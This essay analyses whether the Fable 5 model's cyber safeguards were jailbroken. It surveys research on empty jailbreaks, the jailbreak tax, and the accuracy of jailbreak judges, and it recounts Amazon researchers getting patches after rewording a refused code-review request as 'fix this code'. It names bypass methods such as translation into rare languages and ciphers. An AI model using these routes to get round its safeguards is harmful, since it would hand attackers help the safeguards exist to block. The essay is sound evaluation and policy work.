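In its reply, Anthropic required a "true" jailbreak to give meaningful help with a high-risk activity, but its own definition at launch set no minimum level of harm. In the system card, it defined jailbreaks as deliberate attempts to circumvent a system's safeguards, and it counted custom software and multi-agent pipelines as well as prompts. Under that definition, Pliny's method was a jailbreak if it got Fable 5 to answer something that a safeguard should have stopped.

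Anthropic was already trying to prevent serious help before Pliny posted anything, although narrowing the word during the dispute looks like moving the goalposts. Help Net Security reported at launch that the company was worried about models giving guidance beyond what people can usually find online. The company also built its pre-launch cyber tests around exploits, ransomware, worms and break-ins.

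The narrow definition also has a practical drawback because it combines whether a safeguard failed with whether the failure did damage. A classifier could let through hundreds of requests it should have blocked, and the developer could still truthfully report no "true" jailbreaks as long as none of the answers was dangerous. Developers should want to count those harmless misses because they are useful warnings.

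Schneier, by contrast, called the restriction bypassed without mentioning layers. This is reasonable for someone outside Anthropic, because a customer uses one product and it makes no difference to them whether a trained refusal or a classifier let an answer through.

In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026), first published in The Guardian, Schneier also argues that there is no foolproof way to stop people from using AI models for harmful tasks, and that companies keep their safety trade-offs secret and tell the public to trust them. This complaint applies directly to Anthropic's reply, because the attribution of outputs to Opus 4.8 and the clean usage review both depend on logs that only Anthropic holds. If the public rejects such evidence, little of the reply remains except the general point that classifiers and refusals differ.

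But Schneier was writing about the restriction meant to keep people from using Fable 5 for cyberattacks. Evidence that someone bypassed it would have to include a cybersecurity answer that came from Fable 5 and that the classifiers should have blocked. Screenshots about explosives or psychological manipulation don't meet that standard. Pliny claimed to have cybersecurity material, so Schneier may be right, but the published screenshots are weak evidence of that.

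### What the classifiers are meant to stop

Judging whether the classifiers should have blocked a cybersecurity answer requires understanding the four classes into which Anthropic sorts requests.

Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders, but not all of them are clearly criminal. Defenders regularly practise evading detection software and copying data out of a network to check whether their own systems would catch these activities. Anthropic still blocks requests for help with either, because both are common in real attacks and can do great harm.

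High-risk dual use is the everyday work of professionals whom companies hire to break into their systems. Such a request is legitimate if the target's owner has agreed, but a classifier with access only to the conversation cannot reliably determine whether the owner has.

For finding software flaws, the boundary between the two dual-use classes shifts as other companies' models improve. A flaw that only Fable 5 could find in June might belong in the low-risk class by December, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed.

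The four classes do not cover some activities that people associate with hacking, such as scams that use no malware, cheating in video games and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of these and that it does not consider others harmful. A screenshot of Fable 5 writing a scam message might show a serious problem, but it would not show a bypass of the cyber classifiers.

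### The safety margin and three depths of bypass

In terms of these classes, the safety margin takes in much of low-risk dual use and some benign use.

In an invented example, a classifier receives 10,000 security requests, 100 of them harmful. With a narrow margin, it blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 2,000 harmless ones. The wide margin cuts the number of missed harmful requests from ten to one, but about 95% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Someone who got a random blocked request through would therefore usually obtain nothing dangerous. However, jailbreakers don't choose requests at random, so we can't assume that a particular bypass was minor just because the classifier has a margin.

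A minor jailbreak gets only as far as the safety margin, a narrow harmful jailbreak reaches one behaviour that Anthropic really wants to block, and a universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of such behaviours. Anthropic usually considers narrow harmful jailbreaks low to moderate in severity, because the method does not help the attacker with other tasks. It wrote on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

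An example in the system card seems to fit the middle category. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser while running with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The firm used custom software and many attempts, and it needed five days to adapt a method it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards. It also bypassed the current safeguards on several simpler tasks, with methods that did not work on other tasks.

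The UK AI Security Institute's findings are harder to classify. Its testers sometimes got a series of malicious steps from the model, which sounds more serious than a request from the safety margin. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far minor, which seems too generous given the institute's description. Anthropic may have meant only reports from the public, or the malicious steps may have been milder than they sound. Outsiders cannot tell, because neither organisation has published the prompts.

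The institute's results also bear on Anthropic's statement in the system card that it expected its classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The institute got its first forbidden answers within a few hours. The classifiers therefore fell short if "hold up" means that no forbidden answer gets out. If it means that nobody finds a universal jailbreak, they had not clearly failed by the time of the launch, when testing was still going on. Anthropic did not specify how serious a bypass would have to be to count, so either reading is possible.

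One harmless output does not show how deep a bypass goes, so testers have to try the same method on many tasks. Anthropic tested with tasks that the older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards and not to a lack of skill. Pliny's four subjects make his method sound broad, but it may not be a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's sense, because a method could work on several lightly protected subjects and still fail on most dangerous cyber tasks.

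### The developer draws the line

An obvious objection to this scheme is that the developer decides what belongs in the safety margin, and therefore which jailbreaks count as minor. Anthropic has an interest in how those jailbreaks are classified.

The line between requests Anthropic blocks out of caution and requests it considers harmful matters more than the width of the margin. If Anthropic blocks more harmless requests, a bypass that reaches one of them is still harmless. But Anthropic says it may add items to the prohibited class or remove them. If it moved the evasion of detection software to the low-risk class, a jailbreak that unlocked such help would be reclassified from harmful to minor, even though the model's answers stayed the same.

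Anthropic's own wording is also imprecise about this boundary. In the text of its June 30 post, Anthropic says that a minor jailbreak can sometimes reach "ambiguously harmful behavior", but in a diagram caption in the same post, it describes a minor jailbreak as staying within the safety margin and very unlikely to be harmful. The exploit code in Amazon's report is minor under the description in the text but hard to fit under the one in the caption, because writing exploits is high-risk dual use.

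Anthropic's freedom to call a jailbreak harmless is limited because its list is public, so outsiders can compare the jailbreak with the list and object. For flaw-finding, if someone publishes the prompts, outsiders can also test whether other companies' models find the same flaw. A change in the list is not in itself evidence that Anthropic is hiding failures, because the company has a commercial reason to loosen its classifiers as well as a reputational one. In August, for example, it narrowed the biology margin in response to a real problem for researchers. Still, a verdict of "minor" is much more convincing if someone other than the developer reaches it, using the list in force on the day of the bypass.

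### Five hours and ten minutes

A developer's test results and a public report of a quick jailbreak can both be accurate, even when everyone agrees on which requests the model should refuse. Xander Davies gives an example in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute. The team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for the kinds of biological misuse that its developer had specifically tried to prevent, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request.

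Davies attributes the difference, a factor of about 30, to developers' dedicated work on a small set of dangers. He does not think models become much harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable. In a competition his institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better. Protection therefore tends to be strong where developers have done this work and can stay weak elsewhere in the same model. A system card may mainly cover the five-hour subjects, while people on social media post examples from the ten-minute ones.

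He did not name the model, and the talk appears to predate Fable 5, since it mentions GPT-5 as recent work. He also called attack time a rough measure. The times come from a team that had been breaking models for two years, so a beginner might need far longer than ten minutes.

Fable 5's system card shows a similar contrast. None of the outside partner's harmful cyber requests succeeded, while about 3% of plain harmful prompts got through in the wider test, which was mostly about subjects the new classifiers don't cover.

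Uneven protection could easily explain Pliny's examples on psychological manipulation, and perhaps those on explosives. It does not explain his cybersecurity and chemistry examples, because Anthropic had built classifiers for both subjects. The most useful evidence either side could publish about those examples would be the full request and a record of which model answered.

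## Whether the model's answer was what it seemed

Even if the records show that Fable 5 itself answered a request its classifiers should have blocked, the attacker may have got nothing useful. A model can begin with "Sure, here's how" and then give no instructions, or give detailed ones that are wrong. Its answer can also be correct but too vague to act on, such as hacking instructions to find a weakness and exploit it. In other cases, a different model wrote the answer, as Anthropic said of some of Pliny's examples.

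A careful reader can usually spot an empty or vague answer, but finding an error in detailed instructions requires expertise or testing them.

A guardrail can fail even when the model's answer is useless. If the developer said its model would decline requests for malware, and the model instead complied with broken code, the guardrail failed. A more capable model behind the same guardrail might produce working malware.

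### Empty jailbreaks

In 2023, researchers reported that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. Their paper showed the start of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) and read the answers to the end. Most were empty or incoherent, and the bomb answers contained nothing anyone could act on. The "empty jailbreaks" of the title get past a model's refusal without getting useful help.

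The high figures came largely from how researchers counted successes. Many counted any answer that wasn't a refusal, and some detected refusals only by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The test questions were often poor too. AdvBench, a popular collection of 520 forbidden requests, has 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions, so a method that works on those requests is counted as succeeding many times. Other collections included questions that models answer without any jailbreak, or that nobody could answer from the information given.

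StrongREJECT, the test that Souly and colleagues built instead, has 313 requests that the leading models refused and that have checkable answers. An AI judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does an incoherent answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing scores (0.25 + 0.75) / 2, or 0.5.

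To check the StrongREJECT judge, the researchers had five paid labellers rate 1,361 answers and took the median rating for each. On a 0-to-1 scale, the judge's scores were 0.01 higher than these ratings on average, while scores from searching for refusal phrases were 0.48 higher.

A few jailbreaks still worked well in 2024, though most of the 37 methods tested on the full set of requests scored poorly. An attacker who tried every method on each request and kept the best answer would have averaged at least 0.95 on each of the three models tested. An empty answer is therefore good evidence that a particular method doesn't work, but weak evidence that the model is safe from someone who can try many.

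The problem persists. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests. When they searched the answers for refusal phrases, translating the requests into rarely used languages such as Scots Gaelic looked like the best attack, with 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). When another AI model judged the answers by the StrongREJECT instructions, translation came last, with four successes (2.7%). The researchers then read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that in 31 of them, the model had translated the request back into English without answering it.

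### The jailbreak tax

A convincing answer can still be wrong, and the StrongREJECT score does not test for that directly. To measure how often jailbroken answers are wrong, researchers need questions with known answers. They also need to know how well the same model does without the guardrail, since it may have been bad at the subject anyway. With requests for bomb instructions, researchers usually have neither the known answers nor this baseline.

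Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, solved this by making models refuse harmless questions about biology and mathematics. They used three methods:

- They told the model in its system prompt not to answer questions on the subject.
- They trained the model on examples of refusals, so that it declined the subject without being told to.
- They reworded school mathematics problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's existing safety training made it refuse.

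The rewording itself might have made the problems harder. As a control, the researchers wrote another version of each problem about things like unicorns and magic potions, and kept the problem only if the model could solve that version.

They then applied eight jailbreaks across five sets of questions and counted correct answers. The jailbreak tax is (*B* − *J*) / *B*, where *B* is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse and *J* is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. Refusals do not count as wrong answers, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers the attacker gets.

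The largest drop in accuracy in the study was 92%. In another case, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters normally solved 93.9% of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell by 91%, to about 8%, under a jailbreak that used a second AI model to keep rewording the request. The wrong answers could look like serious attempts. One jailbroken model showed detailed working but arrived at 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20.

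Other jailbreaks, such as retraining the model to answer again or filling the prompt with examples of answered questions, largely preserved its accuracy. So the refusal training had not destroyed the model's ability to answer correctly, and the loss of accuracy came from particular jailbreaks. The researchers also found no clear link between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how good the answers were. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, yet jailbreaking cut accuracy by as much as 26%.

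A tax of 26% hardly protects anyone if the attacker can recognise a correct answer. If each try is independent, the attacker needs about 35% more tries on average, because 1 / (1 − 0.26) is about 1.35. A tax of 91% means about 11 times as many, although extra tries also give the developer more chances to notice the attacker. Someone who asks for an exploit can often run the code to see whether it works, whereas someone who follows a faulty laboratory procedure may lose weeks before noticing the fault. The tax should therefore be a better defence in biology than in hacking.

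### Newer models lose less

Anthropic's researchers have since found strong evidence against relying on jailbreaks to make a model's answers mostly useless. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks in May 2026 on Claude models ranging from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five benchmarks of biological knowledge and reasoning. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it was allowed to think as much as possible before answering.

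Most of these jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards, including outside hackers in Anthropic's reward programme and testers at the UK and US government institutes. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker would. That makes the study more relevant to serious misuse than one that asks each question only one way.

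Much of the improvement came from better decoding. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hid the request in some kind of cipher, and the weaker models often could not work out the question. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Nikolić and colleagues had found that larger Llama models lost about as much performance when jailbroken as smaller ones, but they tested older models and a different mix of attacks. The Claude results are therefore the better guide for a model released in 2026.

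These results are limited to one family of models and to harmless questions substituted for dangerous ones. All the benchmarks were also multiple choice, which tends to make losses look smaller. With four options, a model that understood nothing could score about 25% by guessing. If a jailbreak lowers a score from 80% to 74%, the jailbreak tax is 7.5%, but the part of the score above guessing has fallen by about 11%. This correction is too small to suggest that the answers are useless. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking still scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

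The jailbreaks reduced performance more on reasoning than on recall. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differed in other ways. In a preliminary test, a subset of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on average when a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals had to carry out a task as an agent.

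One possible reason is that small errors compound. If a jailbreak made a model 5% less likely to get each step right, its chance of finishing a task that required ten correct steps would fall by about 40% (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). The researchers suggest a mechanism of this kind but did not test it. An agent that checks its own work could catch some of the errors, so the loss on long tasks may shrink as models improve.

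Strong classifiers might still make jailbreaks less useful by forcing attackers into elaborate disguises. Some evidence supports this, since jailbreaks that added more text to a request generally damaged the answer more. Several complex ciphers got past Anthropic's biology classifier more than half the time, but reduced the model's ability by about a third.

The strongest attack in the study did not show this trade-off. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method, got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifier, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Versions that were better at evading the classifier did no more damage to the answers. The sample of prompts was small. The attack also takes resources to run, but attackers with those resources are the ones a developer has most reason to worry about.

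Zhu and colleagues recommend that a safety case (a developer's structured argument that its system is safe enough to release) not rely on jailbreaks making the model much worse. Their conclusion is more credible because it is inconvenient for their employer. A developer can still argue that a specific published answer is useless, because anyone with the right expertise can check it. But developers who assume that jailbroken answers are generally useless now risk giving themselves a false sense of security, especially about short questions that need more knowledge than reasoning.

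### How judges err

Large tests can produce thousands or millions of answers, too many for people to read. An automated judge can count a useless answer as a success or overlook a harmful one. Precision and recall measure these errors separately. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on 596 answers that three people had already labelled, taking the majority label as correct. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained specifically for this job. The others were small general-purpose chat models given short grading instructions. The last column here follows from the other two, since recall divided by precision is the ratio of reported successes to actual ones.

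| Judge | Precision | Recall | Successes reported for every 100 real ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 117 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 7 |

Depending on the judge, the same answers could therefore make an attack look slightly better than it was or almost worthless. Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. This works reasonably well for the classifier, reducing its count from 117 to 97, but it would reduce the weakest chat model's count from 7 to 6, which is further from the truth. Correcting for both kinds of error also requires dividing by recall. Gao did not tune the chat models' instructions, and larger models might do much better, so the table is stronger evidence that judges need checking than that one type is better than the other.

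Judges that break the decision into parts seem to do better. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six evaluation methods on two sets of human-labelled answers, using the same general-purpose AI model for every method that needed one. The most accurate method on both sets was JADES, which divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. StrongREJECT came second, and the methods that asked for a single overall verdict did worst.

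The researchers who proposed JADES also created one of the two sets, so JADES may have had an advantage on that set. But it also led on the other set, so such an advantage is less likely to explain the whole result.

The second set also shows why a judge's accuracy can mislead. It contained 330 answers, none of them an outright refusal, and people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. A judge that marked every answer as a failed jailbreak would have been right 78% of the time. The method from JailbreakBench, another collection of jailbreak tests, was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the answers it flagged as successful jailbreaks were not.

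Precision was far worse in a study of one small open model, Qwen2.5-3B. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) had two judges, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier, score four million of the model's answers, then labelled 500 of them by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. An answer counted as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in a poor form. After leaving out 37 unclear cases and adjusting for how the sample was drawn, Biroli estimated that only 14% of the answers flagged by Granite Guardian were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier.

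A high success rate from Granite Guardian would therefore be weak evidence of how much harmful help this model gave. But Granite Guardian caught 85% of the harmful answers that at least one of the two judges flagged, while HarmBench caught 30%. A researcher who plans to read every flagged answer might therefore prefer Granite Guardian, but HarmBench is the better choice for publishing the raw count.

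Judges also cannot always be ranked from lenient to strict. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 62.7% success rate for translation attacks with a trained classifier, but 2.7% with their StrongREJECT-style judge. For an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, the rate was 0% with the same classifier and 37.3% with the StrongREJECT-style judge. They had no independent labels to show which judge was right about the stories.

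Human labels also have weaknesses. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report that nine people independently labelled the same 40 answers for an industry benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. Their agreement score was 0.88 for whether an answer was unsafe overall, but only 0.63 for how much practical help it gave, the judgement that matters most for spotting empty jailbreaks. Only one person labelled each of the remaining 819 answers.

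### Correcting a reported rate

False alarms mislead most when real successes are rare. The judge chosen for the MLCommons benchmark, a combination of several AI models, wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Maple and colleagues tuned it to miss few unsafe answers, which tends to produce more false alarms, but they still describe both error rates as above their target.

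If *t* is the true share of unsafe answers, a judge with these error rates would report

0.836*t* + 0.379(1 − *t*).

If a model gives unsafe answers 2% of the time, about 39% of all its answers would be flagged, made up of unsafe answers correctly caught (1.7%) and safe answers wrongly flagged (37.1%). Only about 4% of the flagged answers would be unsafe.

| True unsafe rate | Reported unsafe rate | Share of flagged answers that are unsafe |
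| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 39% | 4% |
| 10% | 42% | 20% |
| 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 90% | 79% | 95% |

The judge would report too high a rate when the true rate is below about 70% and too low a rate when it is above that. It would also understate progress. If a developer cut its model's unsafe answers from 10% to 2%, the reported rate would fall by less than four percentage points instead of eight.

Someone who knows the error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting 0.379 from the reported rate and dividing by 0.457, the difference between 0.836 and 0.379. A reported 38.8% then corresponds to the true 2%. But small mistakes in the error rates can change the result a lot. If the judge flagged 36% of safe answers instead of 37.9%, the same reported rate would mean that about 6% were unsafe.

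The formula can't correct the benchmark's own results. Across eight open models, the benchmark reported unsafe rates of 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack. With a false alarm rate of 37.9%, a perfectly safe model should have scored about 37.9%, and the correction would turn 18.65% into an impossible minus 42% or so. The judge's error rates must have been different in the main test. Maple and colleagues had measured them on a different group of models, using 859 answers to just 15 harmful requests. Perhaps the main test contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. A judge's error rates are only useful for correcting results on answers similar to those used to measure them.

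Better judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. In Mu's larger set, JADES wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks. If 2% of attempts truly succeeded, it would flag between 5.7% and 7.7% of all attempts, depending on how many of the real successes it caught. Most of those flags would still be false.

Low rates of harmful responses in a developer's own tests need the same care. Anthropic's tests scored about 97% of Fable 5's responses to harmful prompts as harmless. The same score could come from a model that gave no harmful responses, if the judge wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones, or from a much worse model, if the judge missed most of the harm.

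Repeated attempts make false alarms even more likely, because many tests count a request as jailbroken if any answer is judged harmful. Even a judge that wrongly flags only 1% of safe answers will probably flag at least one of 100 safe answers, if its errors are independent. Nguyen and colleagues put each of 50 requests to the Llama 2 model 100 times without a jailbreak. Searching for refusal phrases gave a success on every request, partly because some incoherent answers contained no refusal. The StrongREJECT-style judge found a success on half of the requests, and an informal reading by one of the researchers found one on about 42%.

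The judges exaggerated the model's weakness, but it was probably real, and that last figure is still worrying. The model had refused all of these requests when asked once, but it apparently gave a harmful answer to a good share of them when someone simply kept asking.

### Successes that judges miss

When a test produces only a few dozen flagged answers, people can read them all and remove the false alarms. Finding the misses is much harder, because they are scattered among all the answers the judge passed.

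A judge's recall can vary widely between tests. The HarmBench classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers in Gao's test, which used answers that the classifier's developers had assembled to validate it. In Biroli's audit, it caught only 30% of the harmful answers that either judge had flagged. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tests used different definitions of harm and different kinds of answers, but a researcher who relied on the first could badly underestimate how many harmful answers the classifier missed.

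Disguised answers are one likely cause of judging errors. Some jailbreaks make the model reply in code or inside a story, and a judge that can't decode the reply may take it for nonsense. Maple and colleagues left one of their 12 attacks out of the results because their judge couldn't handle it properly. Three of their eight models appeared safer under attack than when asked plainly. The models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have failed to understand the answers. An opening refusal can also mislead a judge when harmful instructions follow it.

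Biroli also read 96 answers that both judges had passed as safe and found that three of them, or 3%, were harmful. The judges had passed about 3.8 million answers. If the sample was representative, roughly 119,000 of those were harmful, about four times as many as the harmful answers the judges had flagged between them. This estimate rests on only three cases, and the audit's broad definition of harm included partial and poor answers. But even if the rate were 1%, the low end of the margin of error, the judges would have passed more harmful answers than they flagged.

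## What the attacker gained that other tools do not give

A jailbroken answer that is complete and correct may still leave an attacker no better off, because a free hacking tool or another company's AI model would have given the same help. Capability gain, also called uplift, is how much the jailbroken model increases the attacker's chance of completing a harmful task. It equals *J* − *A*, where *J* is the chance with the jailbroken model and *A* is the chance with the best other tools within reach. If *J* is lower than *A*, the gain is zero, because the attacker can use the other tools instead.

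People who agree on *J* can still disagree about the gain, because they choose different values of *A*. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of breaking into a server with a jailbroken model, 38% with a rival model and 10% with no AI at all. The jailbreak adds 30 percentage points for someone who had no AI and 2 for someone who already used the rival. Succeeding in an hour instead of a week is also a gain, even if the chance of success stays the same.

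In June 2026 a dispute over this comparison kept Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks.

### From Amazon's report to the export controls

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards within days of its launch on June 9. Anthropic showed the paper to Katie Moussouris, who gives the most detailed account of their method by an outsider in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She writes that the researchers took open-source programs with publicly known flaws and added new code with deliberately planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. Then they asked the models to "fix this code".

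This time Fable 5 produced patches. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether a patch works. Such a script can be close to a proof of concept, which is code that shows a flaw can be exploited.

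Accounts of this last step differ. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), Moussouris described a more laborious process, in which the model's output helped generate test scripts that people could turn into proof-of-concept code in several stages. If people did most of that work, they supplied part of the skill and the model contributed less. Anthropic's first statement, on June 12, mentioned only the discovery of a few known, minor flaws, not the exploit code, so the finding sounded less serious than it did in the company's later account.

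It is unclear why Amazon ran the test. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic about its findings. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned them to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

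Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites an Anthropic source who said that at about 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

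Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks stalled. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What each side said about the finding

Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. It did not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested Fable 5. The closest thing to its own view comes from people familiar with its concerns, who told Axios that these centred on Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept. Jassy's remark to Bessent suggests he saw a problem with the whole industry as well as with one product.

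Anthropic said the attacker gained nothing that other tools do not give. By its account, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also had eight models attempt the one exploit demonstration, and all of them succeeded, including its own small model Haiku 4.5.

Moussouris went further and wrote that the technique "is not a guardrail bypass," which is hard to accept as a description of events. Fable 5 refused a request and then did the work once the researchers reworded it, which is what most people mean by a jailbreak. Moussouris herself told the Washington Examiner that the researchers were trying to get past the guardrails. Her argument that the guardrail was in the wrong place is stronger, because defenders need to make the original request every day and Fable 5 should arguably have answered it. She appeared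 to be the only outside expert who had read the paper, and she read it at Anthropic's invitation, so the public can't check her description against the original.

The government's case is harder to reconstruct. According to Nolan's summary of David Sacks's account on X, a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and he refused. That account does not compare the model with others. But an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says the administration reportedly also reasoned that if US researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. On this reasoning, it hardly matters how limited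 the jailbreak is, because it gives access to Mythos.

The two sides were therefore comparing different things. Anthropic compared the answers that got through the guardrail with those other models give, while officials compared the model behind the guardrail with other models. Both comparisons can be accurate. Going by Anthropic's Firefox test, an attacker who removed every safeguard from Fable 5 would gain about 80 percentage points over Opus 4.8 at building browser attacks. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who had only the results in Amazon's paper would gain nothing. It was unclear how much of the 80-point gain the technique could give an attacker.

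The US government's testing centre, CAISI, was well placed to determine what the attacker gained that other tools do not give. But its only verdict is the one in Anthropic's June 30 post, which concerns the strength of the safeguards and not the attacker's gain. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* offers a possible reason why CAISI published nothing more, which is that administration officials had reportedly told it earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying, when the controls ended, that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but he gave no findings in that statement.

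Officials may also have had evidence that Anthropic never saw. Axios reports that at least five other companies called the administration on June 11 and 12, and *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, refers to reports that researchers at several of them had also jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic believed that the government had received one potential jailbreak. If there were more, Anthropic's comparison does not cover them. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used Amazon's technique, though Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Even if the group did use the technique, that would show only that it had spread, and not that it gave the group anything new.

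### The comparison argument

Anthropic's case against the suspension amounts to this:

1. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to find certain flaws and to write one exploit demonstration.
2. Other widely available models can do the same.
3. A jailbreak gives attackers nothing if they can do the same things without it.
4. Therefore the jailbreak gave attackers nothing.

Almost nobody disputes the first step. The second step has good support, although most of it comes from Anthropic. The Haiku 4.5 result is especially strong evidence, because a serious attacker is unlikely to gain much from an exploit demonstration that a small, cheap model can write. The flaws in the open-source programs were also already public, so an attacker could have read about them.

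Anthropic did not report how often each model succeeded or how much help it had. If Fable 5 finds a flaw on 90% of tries and a weaker model on 30%, the attacker needs an average of 1.1 tries with Fable 5 and 3.3 with the weaker model, which makes little difference to an attacker who can automate the tries. If the weaker model succeeds once in a thousand tries, it still "can" find the flaw, but Fable 5 gives the attacker a large advantage. Testers who already know where a flaw is can also unintentionally steer a model towards it. These omissions matter little for simple, well-known flaws but would matter a great deal for hard ones.

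The security professionals who signed the open letter against the controls agreed with Anthropic that GPT-5.5, Kimi and other models can review code in a similar way. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper. They were vouching for what such models can generally do, which is useful but doesn't replicate Anthropic's test.

The letter also makes the much bolder claim, quoted by Kahn, that the Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". This contradicts Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 does both more effectively than any other model. Kahn adds that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which the UK AI Security Institute tests hacking ability. The letter is convincing about the flaws in Amazon's paper but much less so about the models as a whole.

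#### The route may reach further than the demonstration

The argument is weakest where it moves from premises about the particular results in Amazon's paper to a conclusion about the technique that produced them.

Moussouris stressed that the researchers tried the technique only on known and planted flaws, and that their paper discussed no new vulnerability in real code. But testers have a good reason to work this way, because they can check the model's answers only if they know where the flaws are. The lack of new flaws is therefore due as much to the test's design as to the technique's limits.

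Anyone can ask a model to fix any code. Suppose the code contains a subtle flaw that Mythos 5 would find and Opus 4.8 would miss. If Fable 5 finds and patches it on request, an attacker learns of a flaw that no other widely available model would have revealed. Anthropic calls this "high-uplift vulnerability finding" and says it specifically wants to prevent it.

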